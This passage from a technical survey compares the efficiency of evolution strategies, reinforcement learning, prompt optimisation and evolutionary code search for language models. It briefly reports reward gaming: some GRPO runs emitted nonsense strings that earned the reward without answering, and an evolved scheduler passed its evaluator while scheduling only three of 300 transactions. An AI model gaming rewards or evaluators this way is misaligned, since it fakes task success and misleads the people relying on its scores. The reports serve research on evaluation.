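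ESSAM, the method the paper proposes, reached 78.27%. It first estimates an update in the usual way and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction, where the reward should be lower. It then scores a second set of perturbed copies around that point and applies the resulting update to the original weights. This is meant to steer training towards regions where the reward stays high even if the weights change a little. Each update needs two rounds of evaluation, so ESSAM uses about twice as many responses per update as plain ES, which it beats by 2.3 points. A variant with a smaller population in the first round runs nearly twice as fast and reached 78.02%.

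### Large populations at nearly the speed of inference

The population is only thirty copies partly because large populations run inefficiently on GPUs. A GPU is fast when it fetches a weight from memory once and uses it for many responses. If each response comes from a different copy of the model, the GPU uses each fetched weight for only one multiplication and spends most of its time fetching. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by having each copy answer many problems.

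Sarkar and colleagues make the copies themselves cheaper. For a weight matrix M with m rows and n columns, ordinary ES draws m × n random numbers per copy. Their method, EGGROLL, draws a matrix A with m rows and r columns and a matrix B with n rows and r columns, and uses the perturbation

E = ABᵀ/√r

For r = 1 and a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. It also splits the calculation for an input u:

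u(M + σE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + (σ/√r)(uB)Aᵀ

The first term uses the same M for every copy, so the GPU can compute it for all of them in one large multiplication. Only the second term differs between copies, and it takes little compute. EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary text generation, over a hundred times as fast as plain ES with large populations. Each copy's perturbation is restricted, but the final update sums many of them and can still change a weight matrix in every direction.

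Sarkar and colleagues used this speed to train a small language model from scratch, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The model had six layers of width 256 and predicted text one character at a time. It reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte with the largest population and did far worse with a population of 2. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size as the largest population's, reached 3.58.

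This makes ES look more sample-efficient than backpropagation in tokens of text, but the largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The comparison also uses two different architectures, a recurrent network that computes in 8-bit integers and a transformer in ordinary precision. The transformer was trained with plain SGD, which is usually a poor choice for transformers. A safer conclusion is that training from scratch needs many perturbations even for a small model. A transformer of this size has about 5 million parameters, so the largest population had roughly one copy for every five parameters. On Countdown, ES worked with one copy for every 100 million parameters.

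### Responses, arithmetic, time and memory

EGGROLL also beat GRPO on Countdown when each trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one GPU for the same amount of time, reaching 35% accuracy compared with GRPO's 23%. Evolution strategies need no memory for backpropagation, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 responses in parallel, while GRPO could generate 64. EGGROLL made 618 updates and GRPO made 915. If each update used one parallel batch, EGGROLL generated about 633,000 responses in total and GRPO about 59,000.

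The compute per response also differs. ES only generates text, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. GRPO also trains on the text it generates, which adds 6, for a total of 8. If GRPO penalises drift from the original model, that model must also process the response, which raises the total to 10. The table uses 8 for GRPO and assumes that both methods produce responses of the same length.

| Countdown comparison | Responses, ES : GRPO | FLOP, ES : GRPO | GPU time | Accuracy, ES and GRPO |
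|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 1 : 1 | 1 : 4 | not matched | 60.5% and 43.8% (Dr. GRPO) |
| Sarkar and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters | 11 : 1 | 2.7 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 35% and 23% |

In the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, ES was ahead with the same number of responses and about a quarter of the arithmetic. In the experiment by Sarkar and colleagues, ES was ahead when measured by GPU time, but it used eleven times as many responses as GRPO and nearly three times the arithmetic. GRPO's whole run used as many responses as the first 57 ES updates, so GRPO was more sample-efficient unless ES was already above 23% by then. On GSM8K, ES was again ahead on equal hardware, but the gap in responses was wider, at about 2.1 million for ES and 87,000 for GRPO.

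The comparison also depends on the model. These experiments used RWKV-7, a recurrent language model whose memory stays the same size however long the text gets. A transformer stores data for every earlier token, which leaves less memory for generating responses in parallel. When Sarkar and colleagues tuned Qwen transformers, ES performed about as well as GRPO.

The clearest advantage of ES is that it uses less memory. Backpropagation has to keep intermediate values for the backward pass, and the usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter. PPO also has to store its second network. Sun and colleagues report that tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with PPO requires 314 GiB, whereas the model's weights take up about 15 GiB at two bytes each. Across their models, ES and ESSAM used on average 18 times less memory than PPO and 10 times less than GRPO. Sarkar and colleagues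 used ES to tune a 14-billion-parameter model in 12 hours on 32 GPUs, which raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, from 13% to 30%. They considered GRPO infeasible in this setting because of Adam's memory use. The efficiency ratio may therefore be irrelevant to someone with a fixed set of GPUs, if only ES fits in their memory.

### One attempt or many

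So far, accuracy has meant the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Users who can check answers automatically may prefer to take many attempts and keep a correct one. The measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample n responses to a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k responses drawn from the n are all wrong.

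Training can raise a model's score with one attempt per problem while lowering its score with many. Suppose model A always solves 80 of 100 problems and never solves the other 20, while model B has a 75% chance of solving each problem. With one attempt per problem, A scores 80% and B scores 75%. With two, A still scores 80%, but B scores 94%.

Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found this kind of reversal between reinforcement learning and ES. They tuned six Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. The two methods typically had equal pass@k at k = 2, and beyond that ES led by a margin that grew with k. For the Qwen2.5 models, even the untuned model overtook the one trained by reinforcement learning at large enough k, but it did not overtake the ES model. ES also had higher pass@k on harder mathematics problems, with models of up to 32 billion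 parameters.

A tie at two attempts suggests that reinforcement learning was usually level or slightly ahead with one attempt. That agrees with the GSM8K averages from Sun and colleagues, even though one group favours ES and the other GRPO. The paper by Hayes and colleagues shares several authors with the original Countdown paper and uses its code, so it is more an extension of that work than an independent replication. Hayes and colleagues describe the compute budgets as matched, but for the larger models they compared ES with other groups' published checkpoints.

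Their explanation is that policy gradients keep raising the probability of responses that have already earned a reward, until rarer correct ones almost disappear. ES favours weights whose neighbours also do well, which does less to concentrate probability on any single response. If so, some of the training in reinforcement learning goes toward making the model more consistent, and whether that counts as progress depends on how many attempts the user will take.

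### Why 30 directions can be enough

With 30 random directions and three billion parameters, the ES estimate has a cosine of about 0.0001 with the gradient. Qiu and colleagues call the success of such a small population counterintuitive. It can succeed because training depends on how much a step gains along the gradient and how much damage its movement in other directions does, while the cosine measures only how directly the step moves towards improvement.

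Their update is

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ zₙεₙ

where N is the number of copies, εₙ is the random vector of copy n, and zₙ is that copy's score after subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation s. Each copy's parameters differ from the original by σεₙ. Let g be the slope of the blurred reward, which is the average reward over such copies. The slope contributes σg·εₙ to the score of copy n. If it accounts for a share q of the variance in scores, then σ²|g|² = qs². Averaged over the random vectors, zₙεₙ equals σg/s, so the expected gain from one step is

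α × σ|g|²/s = (α/σ)qs

This formula does not include the number of parameters. On Countdown, α was 0.0005 and σ was 0.001, so each step gained qs/2 on average. If the copies' accuracies had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a tenth of the variance came from the slope, a step would gain 0.1 points. Five hundred steps would gain 50 points, about as much as ES actually gained.

With many parameters, the sideways movement in each step could do enough damage to outweigh the step's gain. A step changes each parameter by about α/√N, or roughly 0.0001, which is one eleventh of the change in a perturbed copy. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so a step does about 1/120 of the damage that a perturbation does. If perturbed copies score 2 points worse on average than the original, a step loses 0.017 points from sideways movement and gains 0.1. If they score 20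 points worse, the loss exceeds the gain and training fails. Thirty directions are therefore enough when random changes to all of a model's weights do little damage on average but still alter its scores measurably.

The same arithmetic explains why Qiu and colleagues found that, for most models, the sizes of the parameter changes after training were almost the same as those of a random walk. After 500 steps, the random part of the movement adds up to about 0.002 per parameter, and the useful part is at most 0.2% of the total distance, far too little to show in a histogram. Their code also restarts the random number generator in every layer, so a copy's perturbations are partly correlated across layers. This correlation seems unlikely to explain the small population, because independent noise performed about the same in preliminary tests.

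We also can't assume that ES follows the ordinary gradient. The convergence proof by Sarkar and colleagues requires σ to be small compared with 1/√d, which is about 0.00002 for three billion parameters. The Countdown runs used a σ 55 times that value. With a σ this large, the gradient of the blurred reward can differ considerably from the reward's gradient at the current parameters.

### What pretraining may contribute

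Qiu and colleagues tentatively attribute the small population to low intrinsic dimension, meaning that changing a few combinations of parameters is enough to adapt a pretrained model. The GSM8K experiment supports this, since reinforcement learning could redirect a model by training only 13 parameters. But ES perturbs all the parameters at once, so it also needs performance to be nearly flat along the billions of other combinations, which the 13-parameter experiment doesn't test. The random-walk result is better evidence for this flatness, because the models improved even though they moved twice as far as a typical perturbation, almost entirely in random directions.

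Another possibility is that good solutions are common near pretrained weights, an idea Gan and Isola developed in 2026 as "neural thickets". If they are right, random perturbations should often produce a copy that is noticeably better at a given task, and selecting such copies should help even without following a gradient. The explanation based on few effective dimensions is compatible with much smaller differences between copies, since ES can accumulate tiny gains over hundreds of steps. Final accuracies can't distinguish the two explanations, but the spread of scores among random copies could. If there are thickets, the best of a few hundred copies should keep its advantage on new problems.

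Both accounts attribute the ease of the search to pretraining, so both fit the contrast between 30 copies for tuning and a million for training from scratch. That contrast is weaker evidence for the role of pretraining than it looks, because the two experiments also differed in architecture, number format and objective, and neither showed how the required population falls as pretraining proceeds.

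The remaining explanation is that policy gradients get noisier as the number of actions in an episode grows. In a language model every token is an action, so a policy gradient assigns credit or blame to every token in a response, including the many that made no difference. ES randomly changes the weights of each copy of the model once, before the first token, and assigns credit to that change as a whole.

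The best evidence for this comes from Qiu and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. Across four runs, the standard deviation of the final reward was 15.5 times as high with GRPO as with ES. Without a strong enough penalty to keep the model close to the original, some GRPO runs also produced models that output short strings of nonsense symbols, which earned the reward without answering the question. This did not happen with ES, even without a penalty. But the training set had only two prompts, so the result may be weak evidence about ordinary training. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that there is still no direct evidence for their explanation of the noise.

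Token-level noise can explain why ES beats reinforcement learning on some tasks, but not why 30 directions are enough. Avoiding token-level noise wouldn't help if the noise from perturbing three billion parameters were worse, so this explanation depends on pretrained models being easy to search. It also predicts that the advantage of ES should grow with response length, but the evidence so far doesn't show that. On the mathematics problems, where responses could run to 3,000 tokens, ES was only competitive. Stronger baselines may be hiding the effect there, and a test would need to vary response length while keeping the task, the tuning and the number of responses the same.

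## Searching for architectures, prompts and programs

A network's weights have a gradient even when a search method doesn't use it, but network layouts, prompt wordings and program texts have none because they change in discrete steps, such as adding a line to a program. Searches for these designs have still produced some of the largest efficiency ratios in machine learning, though several of those ratios shrank when researchers varied one ingredient at a time.

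### Where the savings in architecture search came from

An architecture specifies which operations a network performs and how they connect. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched for architectures by mutation and selection, and scored each candidate by training it. The search used 450 GPUs for about a week, or roughly 3,150 GPU-days, to train some 20,000 networks at almost four GPU-hours each.

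Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2019), in *DARTS*, reached similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, in a few GPU-days. DARTS makes the choice of operation continuous. Where a finished network would apply one operation, DARTS applies every candidate operation o to the input x and adds up the results:

output = Σ pₒ o(x), with pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(α)

Gradient descent can adjust the numbers α because the loss has a gradient with respect to them. DARTS alternates these updates with updates to the network's ordinary weights, and at the end it keeps only the operations with the largest p.

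The compute needed for the search fell by a factor of roughly a thousand, but the gradient may not account for all of the reduction. DARTS also makes all its candidate architectures parts of one large network with shared weights, so the search trains one network instead of 20,000.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, kept the shared weights but picked architectures at random. This set a new record for architecture search on PTB, a language-modelling benchmark, and was highly competitive on CIFAR-10. Even without shared weights, random search that abandoned poor candidates early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method that combines shared weights with reinforcement learning. Most of the saving therefore seems to have come from sharing weights rather than from following a gradient.

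The search space helped too. These methods usually look for a small block of operations that repeats throughout the network, and experts had already chosen the operations and the overall layout. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2020), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, compared eight methods on five datasets with architectures drawn at random from each method's own space. Many of the methods struggled to beat the average random draw. Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, found that in many search spaces DARTS filled the network with connections that merely copy their input, which suited the blended network but made a poor final one. DARTS follows the gradient of a substitute problem, and it only approximates that gradient, because computing it exactly would mean fully training the weights after every change to α.

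### GEPA: rewriting a prompt after reading what went wrong

Language models can also search for designs by reading a failed attempt and proposing a specific change. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) applies this to prompts, without changing the model's weights.

GEPA starts with a pool of one simple prompt, which it scores on a set of validation tasks. In each round it picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on three training tasks. It records the full trace of each run, including the model's reasoning, tool calls and any comments from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error message. A language model then reads the traces alongside the prompt and writes a new version. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three tasks and, if the average score improves, scores it on all the validation tasks and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average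 validation score.

For a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice, the starting prompt was a single line asking for a query. The evolved prompt told the model to look for what the first search had missed. For instance, if the first search had found the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the second query should name the region.

To choose which prompt to build on, GEPA finds the prompts that score highest on each validation task, drops any that another prompt dominates, and picks among the rest in proportion to the number of tasks they lead. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1 and 2, prompt B solves only task 3, and prompt C solves only task 1. A solves everything C does, so GEPA drops C and picks A two thirds of the time and B one third. A search that always picked the prompt with the best average would never build on B. On four benchmarks,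 GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always picking the best prompt.

### Checking "35 times fewer rollouts"

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task.

| Task | Untuned | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts | GRPO's rollouts ÷ GEPA's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
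| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 | 3.5 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 | 3.4 |
| PUPA (keeping private details from an outside model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 | 9.9 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 | 6.7 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 | 13 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 | 13 |

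GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, and GRPO won clearly on AIME. The paper's headline claim that GEPA used "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA had found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000, a ratio of 35.4. IFBench is a poor basis for a ratio because GRPO finished below the untuned model there, so it had made no progress for GEPA to match. GEPA's own gain was 1.7 points, or about five of the 294 test questions. The search also continued to 3,593 rollouts, since nobody could know at rollout 678 that it wouldn't find a better prompt. Over complete runs, the ratio averages 6.1.

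Another of the paper's comparisons is closer to a proper efficiency ratio. GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score after 243 to 1,179 rollouts, depending on the task, which is 20 to 99 times fewer than the 24,000 in GRPO's whole run. GRPO may have reached its best score much earlier, which would make these ratios too high. This is partly offset because GRPO's 24,000 rollouts (500 training steps of 48 each) exclude validation, whereas most of GEPA's rollouts are validation. Counting only training rollouts, GEPA needed 79 to 737 to find its best prompts.

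The gap between GRPO and GEPA is wider in compute than in rollouts. GEPA only generates text, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. GRPO also trained a LoRA adapter, which brings its total to about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If the rollouts are equally long, GRPO used about 18 times as much compute as GEPA on average. GEPA's calls to the model that rewrites prompts hardly change this ratio, since there were only 17 to 90 per task.

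GRPO may have been a weak baseline. On HotpotQA it gained one point from 24,000 rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues report that it accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update, so if these are the same steps as the 500 in the run, it made only 25 updates. They did try several learning rates by hand, and the gap was similar on a version of HoVer when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. Still, as with the Countdown experiments, a stronger implementation could narrow the gap.

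Tests by other groups are less favourable to GEPA, though still positive. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) used it with a DeepSeek model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of the gain came from formatting rules, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which made nearly correct answers match the expected ones. *PrefPO* (2026) compared prompt optimisers on nine tasks. GEPA did best on two, the older method MIPROv2 on three, and the paper's own method on four.

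### What the trace adds to the score

A written trace can carry far more information than the single bit in a right-or-wrong reward. On HotpotQA, GEPA's evaluator lists the relevant documents the system has not yet found. Identifying one article in a collection of five million takes log₂ 5,000,000 ≈ 22 bits. A learner that receives only a right-or-wrong reward has to discover which document it needed by trying queries.

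These bits measure capacity, and most of them are useless later because the next question needs a different document. The useful information is that the second search tends to fail by repeating the first. A model that can already read and generalise may learn this from three traces, while policy-gradient training has to find it by making some queries slightly more likely than others, thousands of times. Agrawal and colleagues accordingly credit the model's "strong language priors" as well as the richer feedback.

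The results by task fit this explanation fairly well. GEPA had its largest leads, 19 and 14 points, on the two tasks whose feedback lists the missing documents. The paper describes no comparable feedback for the two mathematics sets, where GEPA led by less than a point on one and lost by six on the other. However, GEPA led by less than three points on IFBench, even though the feedback there identified which instructions the answer had broken. The rules GEPA learned may not have transferred, because the test used kinds of instruction absent from training.

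GRPO was not given the written feedback, so the experiment varies both the feedback and the search method. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) separates three differences between the methods: what information the feedback supplies, how efficiently the optimiser searches, and which behaviours the method can express. A prompt can only elicit what the model can do when told. That might explain the AIME result, since there may be no short instruction that makes a model better at competition mathematics. To isolate the search method, an experiment would have to give GEPA only the scores, or give a reinforcement learner the written feedback.

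Prompts also have an advantage over weights in that other models can use them. Prompts that GEPA evolved on Qwen3-8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a different company's model, by 9 points without any further search. But a longer prompt adds compute to every later use, whereas a LoRA add-on can be merged into the weights and then adds none.

### Packing circles with evolved programs

Program search uses a similar loop but edits code instead of a prompt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 system, in which a language model edits some of the better programs found so far and a user-supplied evaluator scores the results. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source alternative designed to need fewer samples. It balances promising programs against unexplored ones when choosing what to edit, rejects new programs that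 are too similar to old ones, and learns which of several language models to call.

Many of these systems have been tested on the same problem, which is to place 26 circles without overlaps in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, added two simple baselines with a budget of $20. One repeatedly asks a model for programs, each independently of the others, and keeps the best. The other shows the model earlier programs that ran, chosen at random regardless of score. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran EvoX, an evolutionary method that also evolves its own selection rule, 40 times with 200 proposed programs per run. Unlike the other systems in the table, TTT-Discover also trains the model while it searches.

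| Search | Budget | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, first version | unknown | 2.635862 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 150 generations, about $12 | 2.635982 |
| TTT-Discover, 8-billion-parameter model | 25,600 rollouts | 2.635983 |
| Independent samples | $20 | 2.632 |
| Samples that see earlier programs | $20 | 2.63590 |
| EvoX, average single run | 200 proposals | 2.6141 |
| EvoX, best of 40 runs | 8,000 proposals | 2.6360 |

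ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's first result by 0.005%, but we can't say how much more efficient it was because AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown. The ranking of the other methods depends on the target. Independent sampling was good enough to reach 2.63 but fell short of 2.635 with a $20 budget.

Test-time training does not need 25,600 rollouts to find this packing. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) ran a variant of TTT-Discover with an 8-billion-parameter model and 64 rollouts per round. The variant reached the same packing in round 3, after roughly 200 rollouts.

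ShinkaEvolve's 150 generations also started from a standard prompt that contained hints about the solution. The prompt gives the best known sum as 2.635, suggests circles of different sizes with particular attention to the corners and edges, and recommends specific optimisation routines. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt, and it found the record packing every time. With a prompt that contained little beyond the problem itself, it did so in one of three runs. Six runs are thin evidence, but they suggest that a few sentences of advice can matter as much as the search algorithm.

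### Updating the weights during the search

AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve don't change the language model's weights, so earlier attempts influence it only through the next prompt. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, which trains the model on its own attempts at the single problem to be solved.

Each of TTT-Discover's 50 steps begins by choosing eight starting points from the solutions found so far, favouring good ones and those it has rarely built on. The model makes 64 attempts from each, and a policy-gradient update then changes a LoRA add-on. A discovery needs only one excellent solution, so TTT-Discover weights each attempt in proportion to exp(βR), where R is its reward, instead of maximising the average reward as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Suppose 63 attempts score 1.0 and one scores 1.1. With β = 40, the best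 attempt gets e⁴ ≈ 55 times the weight of any other, or 46% of the total. In practice, TTT-Discover adjusts β so that no update changes the model too much.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts separately on a programming competition problem, which was to write the fastest GPU code for an operation used to predict protein structures. Every search generated 25,600 attempts.

| Search | Fastest program, in microseconds |
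|---|---|
| Independent attempts, no training | 5,352 |
| Training, but every attempt starts afresh | 5,274 |
| Building on earlier programs, no training | 2,061 |
| Both | 1,203 |

The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds. Training alone made the result less than 2% faster than independent sampling, while building on earlier programs made it 2.6 times as fast. Adding training to that made it another 1.7 times as fast. Training was therefore valuable only when combined with selecting earlier programs to build on, probably because attempts that start from scratch rarely produce very fast programs for the model to learn from.

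Searches with and without training use different amounts of compute for the same number of attempts. With LoRA, training on a token takes about twice as much compute as generating it, so the search without training could have made about three times as many attempts with the same compute. That probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because its best and average scores had both stopped improving. A full run with a 120-billion-parameter model costs around $500, or 2 cents per attempt. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) proposes reducing training compute by updating only a small model that suggests high-level changes, while a larger model with fixed weights writes the programs.

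Results on open mathematical problems are more mixed. One problem, posed by Erdős, is to find the lowest possible bound on a certain overlap between sets of numbers. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924, and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. But 25,600 independent samples from the 120-billion-parameter model that TTT-Discover used reached 0.380906, which also beats AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, reached only 0.380965 with the same model and number of attempts. This was not a fair test of evolutionary search, because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that they left too little room for many of the responses.

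### Evolution against sampling for the same tokens

The length of those prompts also affects how much compute the search uses. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, counted the tokens used by three evolutionary methods on five tasks. Each proposed program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contains earlier programs and failed calls have to be repeated. An independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing the two approaches at the same number of programs therefore gives evolution nearly six times the compute.

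With equal tokens, evolution scored at most 5% higher than independent sampling in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it scored 23 to 28% higher. In Oved and colleagues' table, evolution's average lead was 9% with equal numbers of programs and 7% with equal tokens, so correcting a sixfold difference in budget changed the result little. These averages don't quite support their conclusion that the advantage of evolution is often "an accounting artifact".

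The reason is that sampling had almost stopped improving. On the geometry problem, the last doubling of the number of samples raised the score by 1.37%. If every further doubling did the same, sampling would need 15 more doublings, or over 30,000 times as many samples, to make up a 23% deficit. On circle packing, the last doubling added nothing, so sampling might never make up even evolution's lead of 1 to 4%. A small difference in score can therefore reflect a very large difference in efficiency. This matters only if someone needs the last few percent, as people trying to set mathematical records do.

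The results also depend on which model makes the proposals. A replication with Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same split between the two mathematical tasks, but the margins differed in size with a third model.

Checking the winning programs led to a bigger correction. On a task to schedule 300 database transactions, one evolutionary method scored five times as high as sampling, but its best program had scheduled only three of them, and the evaluator had accepted this. After Oved and colleagues disqualified such programs, the lead fell to 2%. Selection makes the problem worse because it builds new programs from whatever scores well. In the worst run, the 69 best programs all used the same trick.

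Gideoni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on nine mathematical problems, giving each method the same budget. Sampling conditioned on earlier programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of them, and independent sampling did so on four. The budget allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and single runs are unreliable. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, for example, Oved and colleagues found that EvoX ranked last of three methods on a data-transfer task when each ran once, but first when each ran 40 times.

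Gideoni and colleagues' best evidence concerns the search space. On one problem, AlphaEvolve and all the methods they tested improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They then reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. The reformulation improved the bound about twenty times as much as the original search had. Researchers had found much the same in architecture search seven years earlier.

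Selection clearly helps on some tasks, though, including the GPU programming problem. TTT-Discover's prompts average about 3,000 tokens and its responses 16,000, so even if independent samples needed no prompt at all, the same number of tokens would produce only about a fifth more of them. Those extra samples can't account for programs that ran 2.6 times as fast. Evolutionary systems can also use fewer tokens on their long prompts. *TurboEvolve* (2026) prompts the model for several different programs in one response, so the context is processed only once for all of them.

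### Whether to charge for pretraining

None of these budgets includes the compute used to train the language model. A program that mutates code at random would almost never produce a working circle packer in 150 generations. ShinkaEvolve can do it because its mutations come from models trained on a vast amount of code and mathematics, and that training took far more compute than the search. The obvious objection is that such a search looks efficient only because its budget omits most of the compute it depends on.

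The usual reply is that the model already exists and serves many other purposes, so only a small share of its pretraining compute should be counted toward each search. This is the distinction between total and marginal trials again. Pretraining a model of 8 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens takes 4.8×10²³ FLOP, far more than either search. Assuming rollouts of 5,000 tokens, an average GEPA run takes 3.1×10¹⁷ FLOP and a GRPO run 5.8×10¹⁸.

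| Searches that share the pretraining cost | GRPO's total FLOP ÷ GEPA's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00001 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 |
| 100,000,000 | 18 |

GEPA saves the same 5.4×10¹⁸ FLOP in every row. Pretraining doesn't affect the choice between the two methods, because both need it. The objection matters when only one side of a comparison has a pretrained model, as when ShinkaEvolve is compared with blind mutation or biological evolution.

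The reply seems right about cost for any widely used model. If a company sets its prices to recover what it spent on training, the $12 for ShinkaEvolve's run includes a share of pretraining, which the count of 150 generations doesn't. But however many users share that cost, each search still starts with everything its models learned in pretraining. The 150 generations therefore measure how far the answer was from what the models already knew and the prompt hinted at, not how efficient mutation and selection are in general.

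By the same reasoning, human work on the particular problem is harder to leave out, because a scoring rule for one mathematical problem may serve only one search, while a language model's pretraining can serve millions. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions.

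## Next-token prediction against reinforcement learning

The searches for prompts and programs all relied on a pretrained language model. Developers usually train such a model further with reinforcement learning, on tasks such as mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Both stages use gradients on the same network, and the two updates look almost the same. For a prompt x and a response y, they are

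next-token prediction: Σ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

policy gradient: R(y) × Σ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability the model gives to token t of the response, and ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability. In next-token prediction, y is text from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, the model writes y itself and R(y) is the reward. Next-token prediction therefore gives the model a correct token at every position, while reinforcement learning gives it one number for a whole response, which may be thousands of tokens long.

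### Ord's calculation

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much information a model can learn from each token of text. A model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries in GPT-3 and 100,000 in GPT-4. Identifying one token takes log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 or log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits, so the model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token. A model that already knows how common each token is can gain only about 11 bits, and one that also uses the preceding text can gain only a few. Ord takes 3 bits as typical for most of pretraining.

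Ord checks this figure against GPT-4. If the model has 10¹² parameters that hold 3×10¹³ bits, and it trained on 10¹³ tokens, it can store 3 bits per token. This check is weaker than it looks because it counts all the memory that the parameters occupy. The experiments that Thinking Machines cite found only 2 bits of learned information per parameter, which would leave GPT-4 with 0.2 bits per token. Thinking Machines also put the loss on typical text at around 1 bit per token, which is lower than Ord's figure. Pretraining may therefore teach 3 to 15 times less than he assumes, but the gap he finds between pretraining and reinforcement learning is much larger than that.

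For reinforcement learning, Ord counts at most one bit per rollout, because the reward indicates only success or failure. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME competition, and a later version used about 23,000, so he takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length. For longer tasks, he uses results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read, and o3 succeeded on half the tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that a million tokens of output would be enough for such a task.

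| Rollout length | Most bits per token | Pretraining's lead at 3 bits per token | Lead at 1 bit per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 0.000001 | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Ord puts the overall gap at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The low end would fit rollouts of about 300 to 1,000 tokens, much shorter than those in the table. Thinking Machines also gives a rough factor of 1,000, for episodes of thousands of tokens. Ord sometimes states the gap per hour of training and sometimes per FLOP. Generating a token and training on it takes 8 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 for pretraining, so the gap per FLOP is a third larger than the gap per token. The gap per hour is larger still, because generation is slow.

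His best argument doesn't depend on how much pretraining teaches per token. A million-token rollout provides at most one bit. If pretraining taught no more per token than that, GPT-4 would have learned at most 10⁷ bits from its 10¹³ tokens, or one bit per 100,000 parameters. Those 10⁷ bits are 1.25 megabytes, roughly the plain text of one long novel, which is hard to believe of a model that can answer questions on almost any subject.

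Ord notes that his figures are upper bounds, and that a model may still learn less from a process with a higher bound. A reward with many levels could carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Bits also differ in value, since success at a task nearly always matters to the user, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely does. He accepts that his argument may be much weaker than it first seems.

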